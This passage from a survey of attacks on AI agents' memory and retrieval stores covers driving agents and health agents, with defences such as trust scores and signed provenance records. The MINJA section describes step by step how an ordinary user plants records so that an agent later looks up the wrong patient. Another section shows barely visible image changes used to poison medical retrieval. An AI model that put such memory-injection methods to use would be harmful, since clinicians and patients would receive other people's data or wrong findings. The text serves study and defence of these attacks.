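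Each test also starts from the position the human driver reached, so the agent never has to continue from its own mistake. On a real road, it would plan again a moment later, when it might recognise that the road is clear and drive on, or might retrieve the same record and keep braking.

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out its plan, and later decisions start from the result. *ReasonBreak* (2026) ran such tests on newer driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, but with attacks other than memory poisoning. Successful attacks caused about three or four additional collisions, depending on which part of the system they targeted. The effect also varied with the model and the type of incident. In some cases, the attack disturbed a path that was already unstable and hid one failure while causing another. *ReasonBreak* concludes that L2 error alone cannot capture an attack's full effect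 on safety.

### When honest experiences make driving worse

Poor records also affect driving plans even when there is no attacker. In a test of Agent-Driver, Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the trajectories in the starting memory and saved no new records. Performance dropped rapidly within the first 500 cases.

In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (October 2026), Jia and Li examined ordinary experiences with no added errors. They used HighwayEnv, a simplified traffic simulator that gives the agent the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Once a second, GPT-4o-mini chose an action such as slowing down or changing lanes. The researchers kept the model and its basic instructions fixed and changed only the memory.

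One of the memories was Jia and Li's own version of the memory in *DiLu* (2023), an early driving agent. DiLu starts with a few cases that people wrote by hand, then adds its own. Each record pairs a description of the scene with the reasoning that led to a decision. Jia and Li also designed a graph memory, which records how vehicles move relative to one another over time.

For each test, the agent collected experiences during eight simulated drives. After a crash, it asked the language model what would have prevented the collision and stored the answer. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on 100 new drives in which vehicles merge into traffic. They repeated this with ten separate sets of experiences.

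| What the model received | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|
| No memory | 51% |
| DiLu-style memory, best set | 67% |
| DiLu-style memory, other nine sets | 11% to 37% |
| Graph memory, best set | 66% |
| Graph memory, other nine sets | 8% to 48% |
| Irrelevant filler text, four versions | 59% to 80% |
| A rulebook condensed from the experiences, ten sets | 3% to 98% |
| One sentence urging caution | 98% |

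Each of the two retrieval memories did better than no memory with only one of the ten sets. If memory were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of at most one success in ten would be (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰, or 1.1%. Adding either memory lowered the share of collision-free drives by about 20 percentage points on average.

The researchers happened to try the best set first. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that memory improved driving by about 15 points.

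#### Filler text and caution

The filler text controlled for prompt length, because a memory adds text as well as information, and extra text can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. The most effective filler was about as long as the graph memory's text and was unrelated to driving decisions. It led to fewer collisions than either memory did with its best set of experiences.

Jia and Li found that the filler made the agent brake earlier. The share of early actions that slowed the car rose from 33% to 45%. Braking early avoids most collisions in this merging task. A fixed program that always slowed down, with no language model, scored 98%.

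A good driver also has to make progress, so the researchers calculated a second score that required a drive to have no collision, finish in time and keep up a reasonable speed. The DiLu-style memory with its best set scored 67%, compared with 40% for no memory and 29% for the most effective filler. Retrieval from a good set could therefore do more than encourage caution, although the agent also followed other vehicles closely.

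The rulebook results show how misleading a small number of tests can be. A language model condensed each set of experiences into at most eight rules, and the agent read all of these rules before every decision. With the first five sets, 97% to 98% of drives were free of collisions. The researchers then stated what result would count against the rulebook and tested five new sets. The collision-free rates were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%. The rulebooks that did well on collisions made the agent so slow that they scored zero on the stricter measure.

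#### Consequences for unverified stores

The same procedure produced all ten sets, and nobody planted a record, so a check on who wrote the records would have accepted every set, including those that made the agent crash most often. Checking records one at a time might also miss the problem, because several lessons that are each reasonable can together make an agent too aggressive or too timid. In another of Jia and Li's tests, an agent with the same memory design crashed in every dangerous episode when using one set and ran out of time in all of them when using another.

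An operator therefore has to test how the agent drives with the whole store, and test again when the contents change. In an attack study, a comparison with a single clean store may not show how much damage the attack caused, because the DiLu-style memory's score varied by 56 points between honest sets. Larger stores may vary less. With 40 drives instead of eight, the scores for two of the sets moved from 67% and 28% to 54% and 60%, and neither new score differed reliably from the score with no memory.

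The study's main results come from one simple simulator and a small model from 2024. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of merging drives, which left little room for memory to help. But in a test with a vehicle that repeatedly stopped and started, Llama succeeded in all 20 drives without memory and in only 60% with the graph memory. Irrelevant filler also lowered its score. The study did not test any model released in 2026.

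The results also depend on how often the agent makes decisions. In small tests of 20 drives each, an agent with the DiLu-style memory scored 40 points higher than one without memory when deciding once every two seconds, 16 points higher at once per second, and 30 points lower at three times per second.

Retrieval had a clearer benefit in *PersonaDrive* (2026), which retrieves demonstrations of how a vehicle drove through comparable scenes. In the Bench2Drive simulation tests, its driving score was 4.6% higher than SimLingo's, a system without retrieval, though the car drove somewhat less smoothly. Additional training on the same routes did not explain the gain. The demonstrations came from existing training data that covered the types of situation in the test, whereas Jia and Li's agent had to learn from a few drives of its own. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends mainly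 on what the store contains.

### How SARAD and RESPOND write and reuse experiences

Two recent research systems add to their stores automatically, and both save a model's proposed correction after a crash.

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help train a smaller driving network. The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for speed and penalties for collisions. Early in training, the language model suggests actions to replace the random ones the network would otherwise try.

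While the car drives without a collision, SARAD saves the situation, the action and the result with a probability of 20%. This keeps the store smaller, but a lucky escape is as likely to be saved as a well-judged manoeuvre. Before each decision by the language model, the system retrieves the k most relevant experiences and adds them to the prompt. After a collision, it asks the model to choose again, forbids the action that failed, and stores the new choice. Wu and colleagues do not describe any test of the new choice before it is stored.

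SARAD consults the language model less often as training continues, which avoids slow responses in the finished system. By then, a bad record may already have influenced the network, and deleting the record would not undo that training. The network's own rewards and penalties would correct some of the effect, particularly if the bad advice led to collisions.

A separate collision predictor can replace a risky action with one set by a safety rule, such as emergency braking. This could prevent a bad record from causing a crash, but it protects less against a needless stop, because braking is one of the predictor's responses to danger.

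The reported results show little sign that retrieval itself helped. Two versions of SARAD differed only in whether they retrieved experiences. In the later part of training, the average drive lasted 24.39 seconds with retrieval and 24.41 without. The published learning curves show one training run per version, so small differences may be due to chance.

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces text descriptions with a grid of five rows and three columns around the car. Each cell contains a risk level from 0 to 3, so there are 4¹⁵ (about 1.07 billion) possible patterns. The system stores each pattern with an action. A second layer of memory stores simpler rules about danger in front, behind or to one side.

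When the risk in front or behind is high, RESPOND first looks for an identical pattern. If it finds one whose action has a confidence score of 1, it carries out that action without calling the language model. If it finds no exact match, it uses the simpler rules to narrow the options, and the language model chooses among them.

After most types of crash, GPT-4o reviews what happened and proposes a better action. RESPOND stores this proposal with a confidence score of 1, although it has not yet tried the action in that situation. The next time the same pattern appears at high risk, the system can act on the proposal directly. An error in GPT-4o's review could therefore affect the car's driving at a dangerous moment without another model check.

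RESPOND also stores a mirror image of each pattern, so a lesson about the left lane also produces one about the right. This doubles what the system learns from a crash, but it also copies any mistake. Two scenes can differ even when their patterns match exactly. For example, the risk calculation uses the front point of each vehicle, so it can misjudge the danger from a long lorry.

In HighwayEnv, RESPOND completed all its drives without a collision in the easiest traffic setting, compared with 70% when it had no memory. In the densest traffic, it completed 70% with memory and 35% without. It built this memory from only six crashes. These are large gains, but Chen, Huang and colleagues did not report repeating the test with different sets of crashes, and Jia and Li found that changing the set could reverse a result. Jia and Li also built a memory inspired by RESPOND, which performed badly,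 but it failed to reproduce many of the original's decisions, so its score is not evidence about RESPOND itself.

### Distance from vehicles on public roads

None of these experiments put an agent with an experience memory in control of a car in public traffic. SARAD drove only in simulation, as did Jia and Li's agents. RESPOND's real-world test used 53 dangerous lane changes from highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic. Experts judged its proposed action safer than the human driver's in 45 cases, but no vehicle carried out the proposals. Chen, Huang and colleagues say they did not aim to show that the system was ready for deployment.

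The simulations also remove much of the difficulty of driving. SARAD receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle and chooses from five actions. It makes one decision per second, so a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 25 metres between decisions.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, field-tested a language model with a memory in real vehicles. Their system, Talk2Drive, turns spoken requests such as "I'm in a hurry" into control code and uses past feedback to adapt to the driver. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, the model writes notes during a drive that other models can also use, so an error in the notes could pass to those models.

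This research does not establish whether the driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems on public roads in 2026 retrieve text or past cases while driving. An attack on an experience memory can affect only vehicles that do. For those vehicles, the risk depends on who can write to the memory and whether the vehicle checks a retrieved action against current road conditions before carrying it out.

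## Health agents: shared patient-record memory and medical references

In a hospital, many people may write to the same agent memory simply by using the agent. When a nurse asks EHRAgent for one patient's latest potassium reading, the code it stores can help a doctor who later asks for another patient's reading. Developers often let all users share one memory because a single user seldom asks enough questions to build a useful collection.

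Sharing also lets one user's interaction affect another user's patient. If the stored code looks up the wrong patient, a later user may receive a normal-looking list of someone else's medicines. This is harder to notice than the record deletion that Chen and colleagues tested with AgentPoison. Read-only access to the database would prevent deletion but would not stop the agent from reading the wrong row.

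### How MINJA links two patients

Dong and colleagues call their attack MINJA, short for memory injection attack. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the stored records or change anyone else's questions. The aim is that when a clinician later asks about patient A, the agent looks up patient B instead. A finished planted record has this form:

(q_A, [A → B, R_B])

Here q_A is an ordinary question about patient A, and R_B is the reasoning for the same question about patient B. A → B is a false link between the two patients, such as a claim that the hospital now keeps A's data under B's number. The link justifies using a different number from the one in the question. The link has to be general because the attacker doesn't know what the clinician will ask.

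The attacker can write only the question, since the agent generates the rest. The attacker asks about patient A and includes the false claim linking A to patient B. If the agent accepts the claim, it writes code for patient B, and the system stores the question with that code. The claim makes the stored question less similar to what a clinician would type. The attacker then repeats the request, each time with less of the claim, and the agent keeps writing code for patient B because it retrieves its own earlier answers as examples. The final stored question looks ordinary, and only the stored answer contains the false link.

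The attack works only if the system saves the attacker's cases. In these tests, EHRAgent stored every case it ran, not only the successful ones, because users could not judge whether a database answer was right.

### MINJA's success rates

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answered questions about two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP, a shopping agent, searched a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. A third agent answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

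The researchers chose nine pairs of terms for each combination of agent and dataset, such as two patient numbers or two medicines. For each pair on EHRAgent and RAP, they randomly mixed 15 attack questions with 50 legitimate ones, then asked 30 new questions containing the targeted term. EHRAgent's memory started with four genuine cases, while the other two agents' memories started empty.

| Agent and dataset | What the attacker swaps | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
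|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | One patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | One medicine for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, simulated shop | One product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, simulated shop | One product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

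Injection success is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the attacker's intended reasoning. Attack success is the share of later test questions for which it produced that reasoning. Injection success averaged 98.2% and attack success averaged 76.8%. Attack success was lower for swapped patients, at 57.0% overall, and ranged from 43.3% to 76.7% across the nine pairs of patients.

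Dong and colleagues scored the agent's reasoning separately from its performance on the task, so their attack success rate is not quite an end-to-end rate. An agent may decide to look up patient B and then write code that fails. In the AgentPoison experiments, the agent's stated plan and its final action often differed, so the share of clinicians who would receive another patient's data could be lower than 57%.

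The attack was again hard to detect from routine performance. On questions without the targeted term, average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points for the health and shopping agents, but by 10 points on the exam questions, where planted records displaced useful examples.

#### The effect of more legitimate records

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate questions in the mix, using three pairs per dataset. The table gives attack success for EHRAgent.

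| Legitimate questions | MIMIC-III, swapped patients | eICU, swapped medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% |

The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and have much the same structure for every patient. A genuine case about patient C may therefore resemble a new question about patient A closely enough to displace a planted record. Injection success on MIMIC-III also fell, from 100% to 82.2%. Hospital staff probably ask many such questions, which would make this kind of swap harder.

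#### Detecting the attack questions

GPT-4o was tested as a detector that judged each incoming question. When told to look for this specific kind of substitution, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU, but none of those aimed at the shopping and exam agents. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the MIMIC-III attacks, 121 of the eICU attacks, 53 of 135 shopping attacks and 29 of 90 exam attacks. With this broader instruction, it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate MIMIC-III questions, and staff would soon learn to ignore such frequent false alarms.

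Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack in its basic form. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone else's account, but doing so requires more than ordinary use of the agent. The greater drawback is that staff would no longer benefit from one another's cases.

Checks on single questions or records can also miss EvoBreak, an attack presented in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) that uses several experiences, each harmless when reviewed alone. MINJA's records, by contrast, contain a false statement that a reviewer could find.

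### A re-test with genuine records in memory

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested MINJA on a patient-record agent. They argued that an agent in regular use would already have relevant cases in its memory. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a patient's last intensive-care stay, and repeated the attack with 50 different wordings of the false claim.

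| Genuine records at the start | Attack questions | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the memory started empty, every example the model received was malicious. The six genuine records changed this almost completely. Four contained general health questions, and two other questions about the targeted patient.

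The ranking method helps explain the size of the drop. Like the original EHRAgent, this agent ranked cases by Levenshtein (edit) distance. If an attacker appends a 100-character claim to a clinician's question, the result is exactly 100 edits from that question. The distance between two texts can never exceed the length of the longer one, so if the clinician's question and a genuine stored question are both shorter than 100 characters, the genuine one must rank above the attacker's version, whatever it is about.

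A complete MINJA attack avoids this disadvantage because its last stored questions no longer contain the claim. In the re-test, every attack question still contained part of the claim, and the researchers used the version without it only to test the result. They also submitted two or four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues started with 15 and repeated each in shorter versions. The re-test therefore shows that a small, unfinished attack fails against a few genuine records. For a full attack, the 31.1% that Dong and colleagues measured with 100 legitimate questions is probably a better guide than 7%.

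The rate rose to 38% because an agent that retrieves ten records receives the whole memory, six genuine records and four planted ones, so ranking can no longer keep the planted ones out. The 38% therefore measures how often GPT-4o-mini followed four bad examples when it also had six good ones. For Llama, the memory grew during the tests, so it may have held more than ten records.

#### Which patients the genuine records protect

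Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a working hospital, where they expect an agent's memory to hold millions of records. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that the total number of records matters less than how many closely match the question. The re-test did not separate the effect of the two records about the targeted patient from that of the four general ones. An attacker might do better by targeting a newly admitted patient, who has no earlier cases in the agent's memory.

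Genuine records can also protect a patient even when their code is wrong. The study's appendix shows the code in the two records about the targeted patient. One has a placeholder instead of a laboratory test number, so its code could not have answered the question in that record. It may still have helped by giving the model an example that used the right patient number.

#### Limits of the re-test

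One pair of patients and one question are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, especially since Dong and colleagues' results varied by more than 30 points between pairs. Percentages such as 6.67% and 52.94% cannot come from exactly 50 tests, so the number of completed tests must have differed between conditions.

The study's injection rates are also hard to interpret. With genuine records present, the rate was 27% for GPT-4o-mini and nearly 100% for Llama. Sunil and colleagues attribute the low rate to the GPT-4o-mini agent not retrieving the planted records, and the high rate to the Llama agent accepting them into memory. Retrieving records and accepting them into memory are different steps, so the two rates don't show that GPT-4o-mini was better at refusing bad records.

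Neither study of MINJA used a model released after early 2025. The closest evidence on newer models comes from the trigger attack by Wang and colleagues, but it does not show how those models would respond to a false link between patients.

### A trust score that approved malicious records

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores the record only if the score is high enough. A guard, which runs on the same language model as the agent, judges whether the code is safe and relevant and whether the answer is correct. Further checks compare the answer with the dataset's answer key and look for wording that redirects one patient's data to another. The system can also run the code again in isolation. During retrieval, it gradually lowers the scores of older records and excludes those below a threshold.

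The researchers ran 101 malicious questions against this defence with each of two models.

| Result | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Highest score of a rejected record | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious records among those stored | 0 | 54 |
| Score of every stored record | None stored | 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept out every malicious MINJA record by storing no new records at all, so the agent gained nothing from having a memory. Only two of the rejected records came from malicious questions, and the researchers think the guard had probably stopped most of the other malicious questions earlier.

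With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 54 malicious records (66% of the total) and 28 legitimate ones. All of them had perfect scores, so raising the threshold would not have helped, and filtering at retrieval would not have removed any malicious records either. The defence probably also rejected some legitimate records. The test used 101 malicious questions, so if each produced at most one candidate record, at most 47 of the 69 rejected records were malicious and at least 22 were legitimate.

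The answer key should have given this defence an advantage that a hospital would not have, yet it did not prevent the failure. One possible reason is that the agent sometimes ignored the false claim and answered correctly. The record of that exchange would then pass a check on its answer, even though its question still contained the claim. All 54 malicious records contained a marker word that the study lists among its keyword checks, so those checks either did not run or had too little effect on the score.

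#### Why a model's confidence is not verification

A hospital sometimes creates two files for the same person and later merges them, so a statement that patient A's data are now under B's number can be true. A guard that sees only this text must give it the same score whether or not the merge took place, however capable the model is, because the text is the same either way. The score can reflect only how plausible such a statement is in general.

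To verify the statement, the system needs information that would differ if the merge had not happened. The hospital's authoritative register of patient identities would provide it, as long as the person who wrote the statement cannot edit the register. Park and colleagues found the same limit in software security.

The guard and the agent in this defence used the same model, so text that misled one was likely to mislead the other. A second check by the same model therefore adds little. All 82 stored records had scores of 1.0, but only 34% were legitimate, so the scores were not reliable probabilities.

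### Poisoned medical images and reports

Health agents also retrieve medical literature, guidelines and images. For example, the retriever in a system that reads X-rays can find stored X-rays similar to a new one and give the language model the radiologists' reports on them as evidence. This is called multimodal RAG because it works with images as well as text.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added altered image-and-report pairs to the stores that medical AI systems search. Their simulated attacker does not know what users will ask but has a sample of images like those in the store. Chest X-rays closely resemble one another, so their embeddings form a few dense groups. The attacker makes small, barely visible changes to an image that move its embedding towards the centre of a group, so the system retrieves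 the altered image for many new X-rays.

The reports contained subtle changes because models often use their training to correct obvious medical errors. The altered text might overstate or understate a finding, replace a diagnosis with one that looks similar in an image, or change the stated urgency of follow-up. Doctors can reasonably disagree about such matters, so a model has less reason to reject the text.

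#### Design and results

The study used two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the specialist medical model LLaVA-Med answered questions, wrote X-ray reports or classified tissue. The researchers planted 40 pairs in each store, less than 1% of its contents, and in the main tests the system retrieved one pair per question.

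The attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average. The table shows GPT-5's scores with SigLIP, one of the three image retrievers in the study.

| Task and collection | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3% | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
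| Factual consistency of reports, IU-XRay | 61.1% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| Tissue classification, CRC100k | 45.4% | 95.1% | 85.8% |
| Tissue classification, MHIST | 31.4% | 67.0% | 55.4% |

For questions and classification, these are not ordinary accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. If a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, the score is:

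(a − c) / (1 − c)

On yes/no questions, c is 0.5, so the fall from 77.8% to 71.7% on MIMIC-CXR corresponds to a fall in ordinary accuracy from about 88.9% to 85.9%. GPT-5 usually did better with the poisoned store than with no retrieval at all. The exception in the table is the multiple-choice task, where poisoning removed the benefit of retrieval and GPT-5 did slightly worse than with no retrieval.

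The average is modest partly because most questions did not retrieve a planted pair. On IU-XRay with another retriever, CLIP, a planted pair ranked first for 32.6% of queries. GPT-5 scored 44.4% on the MIMIC-CXR multiple-choice questions that did retrieve a planted pair, far below the 74.7% it scored without retrieval. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions, and the study gives no clean-store score for the same subset to compare against.

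#### Filters and human reviewers

On IU-XRay with CLIP, 75.9% of queries had at least one planted image-report pair in the top five results. A filter that checked whether each report matched its image lowered this to 57.9%, while the other six filters left it between 70.4% and 75.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the attack as robust to all seven, but the drop of 18 percentage points from such a simple check suggests that comparing text with images is worth developing.

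Two doctoral students in medicine also tried to find altered texts in a pool of 200. Yang and colleagues report the result as an F1 score, which combines how many altered texts a reviewer finds with how many of the reviewer's flags are correct:

F1 = 2 × (altered texts found) / (texts flagged + altered texts present)

With only two altered texts in the pool, the average score was 0.087. A reviewer who flagged 21 texts, including one of the two altered ones, would get the same score: 2 × 1 / (21 + 2). With 20 altered texts, the average rose to 0.486. The test was small, and the participants were students who worked from the texts alone. A practising radiologist who compares each report with its image might find more of the errors.

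The study covers only two-dimensional images and assumes that the attacker can add pairs to the store. Few outsiders could do this to a hospital's own archive, but the risk is greater when a developer builds a store from collections that other people supply.

### Misinformation in training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin et al., 2025) examines a different kind of poisoning, in which attackers place false medical text in the data used to train a language model. The study simulated this attack on the Pile, a large public training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers worked, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers.

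That is one part in 100,000, but it can't be compared with the share of planted records in a knowledge base, because training data affect the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all its later output, while a planted record affects only the answers to questions that retrieve it.

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| When the false text takes effect | After the developer trains a model on it | As soon as a question retrieves it |
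| What a reviewer can inspect | The training data, if the developer kept and released them | The records retrieved for a particular answer |
| How to remove it | Retrain or correct the model | Delete the record and anything the system derived from it |
| Effect of changing the model | Another model may not have the error | The new model receives the same record |

The amount of true text on a subject may matter in both cases. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most common medical concepts in the Pile, while names of specific medicines were among the rarest. There would therefore be fewer true statements to counter a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine, much as there are fewer to counter a planted passage on a narrow question.

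Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, so Alber and colleagues developed a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. It could also be used on answers from a retrieval system, because it examines the output regardless of where an error came from. It cannot confirm facts about an individual patient, since a general medical database doesn't contain them.

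### Retracted papers

Unlike many other sources, medical papers often have a public record that shows when they are no longer reliable. Journals publish retraction notices, and databases such as PubMed list them. AI tools still repeat retracted work, even without an attacker planting it.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. Ten were the most cited retracted papers, and five were recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether and why it had been retracted.

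| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

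The three tools in the last rows are designed for scientific research, but none answered every question correctly for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools use fixed databases that do not regularly receive new retraction notices. Their test could not confirm this, because a wrong answer could come from missing data or from the model mishandling the data it had. The final question told the tool that the paper had been retracted, so a tool could fail the full set by giving the wrong reason for the retraction.

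Labenbacher and colleagues assessed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health literature. Only health professionals can use it, so its answers are closer to clinical decisions than a general chatbot's. The researchers report that it performed well on topic overviews but answered all five questions correctly for only two of 13 papers. A good overview is therefore weak evidence that a tool can recognise a retraction.

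A tool can also avoid citing a retracted paper by failing to find it. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 93 retracted stem cell papers by asking which study had reached a given conclusion. A good answer would identify the paper and mention its retraction.

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned a retraction | Answers with invented references |
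|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 of 93 | 5 of 93 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 of 93 | 15 of 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 of 93 | 82 of 93 |

DeepSeek-V3 almost never used a retracted paper, but only because it usually invented a reference instead. ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 found most of the retracted papers but often failed to warn that they had been retracted. None of the models described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

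How the user phrases the request also matters. A 2025 news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. In another test, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o mini to rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers, without asking whether any had been retracted. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or similar serious concerns. The model rated most of the papers highly.

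Most of these models are old, and the tests used free or general versions, so the figures may not apply to paid clinical tools in late 2026. Those tools still need to look up a paper's current status, because a model's training data can't include retractions that happen after training.

### An invented disease

A Swedish experiment shows how a planted medical claim can reach users. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and attributed it to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real.

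The team had made the hoax easy to recognise. The papers thanked people from television series, and at least one stated that its contents were invented. Some chatbot answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations such as allergies and conjunctivitis.

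Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how web text enters training data. But the first answers appeared only a few months after the posts, which is quick for a new model's training, so some may have come from live web search. The published accounts do not separate the two routes. The route affects the remedy, because removing the preprints would soon stop a search tool from finding them but would not change a model already trained on them.

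The preprint server has since removed both papers, but other researchers had already cited the work, and a peer-reviewed journal article had described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. A system that compares sources would have found blog posts, preprints and a journal article in agreement, although all of them came from the same fabrication.

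## Checking records before they are stored

An admission check is a test that a record must pass before the system stores it. In the bixonimania case, a reviewer who read the preprints in full could have kept them out of a knowledge base, because at least one stated that its contents were invented. After the system stores a false record, the retriever or the model has to catch it at every query.

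### Four questions about a record

Before a record is stored, a check can cover who wrote it, whether it has changed since then, whether it is true, and whether it applies where an agent will use it. Authorship and changes make up the record's provenance, or documented origin and history, which software can often verify with cryptography. Checking truth and applicability requires evidence from outside the record.

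Suppose the council in the Mill Road example signs its speed-limit notices digitally. Its software computes a hash of the notice, then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the council holds. The result is the signature, which anyone can test with the council's public key:

Verify(public key, notice, signature) = true or false

A signature check passes only if someone with the private key signed exactly the text being checked. For example, a council signs a notice in January that the speed limit is 50 km/h. If an attacker changes "50" to "80", the check fails. But if the council lowers the limit to 30 in March and an operator checks the original January notice in April, the check still passes, even though the notice is out of date.

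| Question | Evidence needed | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The council's public key | The council |
| Has anyone changed it? | The text and its signature | No |
| Is it true? | The order now in force, or the road sign | Not since March |
| Does it apply here? | The car's position | Not on the Mill Road in the next town |

The signature stays valid throughout. It would also be valid if a clerk mistyped the limit before signing, or if a thief used the council's key. An expiry date would help with outdated notices only if the council can predict when a limit will change.

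### Signed records and change histories

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, built a tool that creates a signed provenance record for every chunk of a document. When a document arrives, the tool splits it into chunks and hashes each chunk's exact text. It adds the web address, the supplier, the time and the verdicts of any poisoning detectors, then signs all of this together. It records the supplier separately from the address because one compromised organisation may publish at many addresses.

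The operator of the knowledge base, not the supplier, signs these provenance records. A signature therefore proves only what the operator's software recorded when it admitted the chunk, and it is still valid if the software recorded the wrong supplier. It also stays valid if someone attaches the record to a different chunk. To detect this, the tool has to recompute the chunk's hash and compare it with the one in the record.

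An operator can also sign a snapshot of the whole store with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each chunk, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. For four chunks with hashes h₁ to h₄, this is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Changing any chunk changes the root, so one signature on the root covers every chunk. An auditor can check the first chunk against the signed root using only that chunk, h₂ and H(h₃, h₄). A store of about a million chunks requires 20 such hashes per check. A series of signed roots gives a history of the store's versions. *TrustRAG* (2026), a blockchain-based design unrelated to the filter of the same name, describes an earlier protocol that relies on a single signer and such a snapshot, and notes that this protocol equates trustworthiness with provenance.

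Other designs keep the history on a blockchain, a log that many computers copy and extend, so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) logs what each source contributed and how reliable it has been, which protects the reliability scores from tampering. A source could still supply a false record after earning a good score with accurate ones.

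Insiders remain a problem for all these designs. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite an early version of RAGShield, a system that signs documents and gives trusted sources more weight in retrieval. Its developer reported no successful attacks from five types of attacker, but a 17.5% success rate for an insider who edited a document in place. Kapelinski and Kreutz exclude such edits from their own tool's scope because they assume that the operator who holds the signing key is trustworthy.

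### Expert review in D-RAG

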